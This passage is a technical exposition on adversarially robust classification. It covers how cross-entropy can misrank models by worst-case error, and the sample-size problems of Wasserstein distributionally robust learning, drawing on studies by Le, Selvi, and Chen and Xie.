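The attacker can move 99% of the mass to the exceptional point, where the first model has a tie, which counts as an error. But the loss at a tie is only log 2 = 0.693, barely more than for a narrowly correct answer, and the remaining 1% of the mass adds almost nothing. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects the first model. Similar constructions exist for every order and every positive radius, with the gap in error arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. With ten labels, the losses for right and wrong answers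 overlap even more, because a correct answer can have a loss of up to log 10 = 2.30, while a wrong one can have a loss as low as log 2.

The theorem also covers the hinge and logistic losses, and its condition holds for the ramp loss. This is consistent with the result for linear classifiers, where the ramp appears after the worst case over errors has been worked out, and the learner averages the ramp over the original data. In the theorem, the attacker maximises the loss over the ball.

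Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 models. They compared a reference network with eight others, using attacks to estimate worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy. One of the eight had both higher distributional accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network at p = 1, 2 and ∞. They then chose a single unmodified test image for each of the eight pairs and used it as the whole data set. In every pair, the model with the lower cross-entropy misclassified the image, while the other correctly classified the image and every altered version of it that they tried.

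The second comparison shows that extreme reversals don't require artificial classifiers, but its images were selected, so it can't show how common such reversals are. The first is closer to practice, although its figures are lower bounds from attacks, and a stronger attack could change the order. The theorem allows any measurable scoring function, including one that is wrong at a single point, and needs only one or two data points. It also compares imperfect models. In the table's example, a model that gives the true label a probability of 99.9% everywhere has a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.001, lower than that of both models compared, so complete minimisation would find a robust classifier. The practical risk arises when training stops short of the minimum or the model class contains no such model. A learner can reduce this risk by training with a surrogate and then comparing the finished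 models by their worst-case error.

### From the training sample to the population

High distributional accuracy on a training sample is useful only if it carries over to new data. Selvi and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between training and test performance is wider for models trained with pointwise adversarial training than for ordinary models. If a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the sample contains the true distribution P, then accuracy on P is at least the distributional accuracy on the sample. This holds for all classifiers at once, including one chosen after looking at the sample.

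The difficulty is the radius. For distributions with light tails, Selvi and colleagues collect results showing that the W_1 ball contains P with probability 1 − η if ε is at least of order

(log(1/η)/N)^(1/n),

where n is the number of features. (This relies on their finite cost for label changes.) The exponent comes from geometry. N points spread over an n-dimensional cube of side 1 leave gaps of about N^(−1/n), and most of the mass of P has to travel about that far to reach a sample point.

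| Number of features | N^(−1/n) for 10,000 examples | N^(−1/n) for 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | 0.996 |

These values omit constants but show the trend. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, using a hundred times as much data barely changes the radius, and halving the radius would take 2^3,072 times as many images.

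One way to avoid this problem is to drop the requirement that the ball contain P. Suppose the classifier is fixed before the test set is drawn, and its distances to error are known. Its distributional accuracy around P then depends only on the robustness curve F, a function of one variable. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve measured on 10,000 examples lies within 1.4 percentage points of F at every radius, with 95% confidence. The duality formula averages a function that falls from 1 to 0 as D grows, so the measured distributional accuracy is also within 1.4 points of the true one, for every finite order and every positive radius.

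Training is harder because the classifier depends on the sample, so the estimate has to hold for every classifier in the class at once. For linear classifiers, the examples within a given distance of an error form a half-space for each label, and standard results on half-spaces imply that the sample size needs to grow only in proportion to n. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* likewise bound the loss over a restricted class instead of requiring the ball to contain P, so a radius of order 1/√N can be enough.

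If the class contains every measurable classifier, the dependence on dimension returns. Chen and Xie study this case in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, using the error count and a W_1 ball in which labels may change at a finite transport cost. They first let the attacker move mass only between the sampled inputs, solve for the best labels there, and then give every other input the label of its nearest sampled input. The size of the resulting optimisation problem is proportional to N and doesn't depend on n. Dependence on n is the "curse of dimensionality" that Chen and Xie claim, in their subtitle, to bypass.

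For normal classes with a common covariance matrix, Chen and Xie bound the number of examples needed to bring the optimal worst-case error within a tolerance τ of the lowest possible clean error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows like τ^(−2n−2), where n is the number of features. With ten features, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about four million. The radius must also shrink in proportion to τ², as the square-root law for the W_1 error at small budgets would suggest.

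They also show that the radius must not be too small. If ε is at most 1/N times the smallest distance between two sampled inputs, the best labels are the observed ones, and the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which reproduces every labelling error in the training data. A large margin on the sample therefore does not protect against overfitting when the class of classifiers is unrestricted.

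Selvi and colleagues shrink the set of distributions by using a second data set from a related source, such as synthetic data or handwriting from other people. If P lies in a ball around each data set, it lies in the intersection of the two balls, and the learner needs to guard only against distributions there. Finding the best logistic classifier for the intersection is NP-hard even with one example in each data set, so they solve a convex approximation. The radius of the second ball must cover both the sampling error and the distance between the two sources, which is usually unknown. The exponent 1/n remains in both radii, so the extra data helps but does not improve the rate.

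The intersection method had the lowest mean test error on each of ten standard data sets under ℓ_2 attacks of size 0.05. Using only the ball around the training sample came second, ahead of plain pointwise training. Selvi and colleagues chose the radii by cross-validation, so these results support the method as a form of regularisation but don't test whether the balls contained the true distribution.
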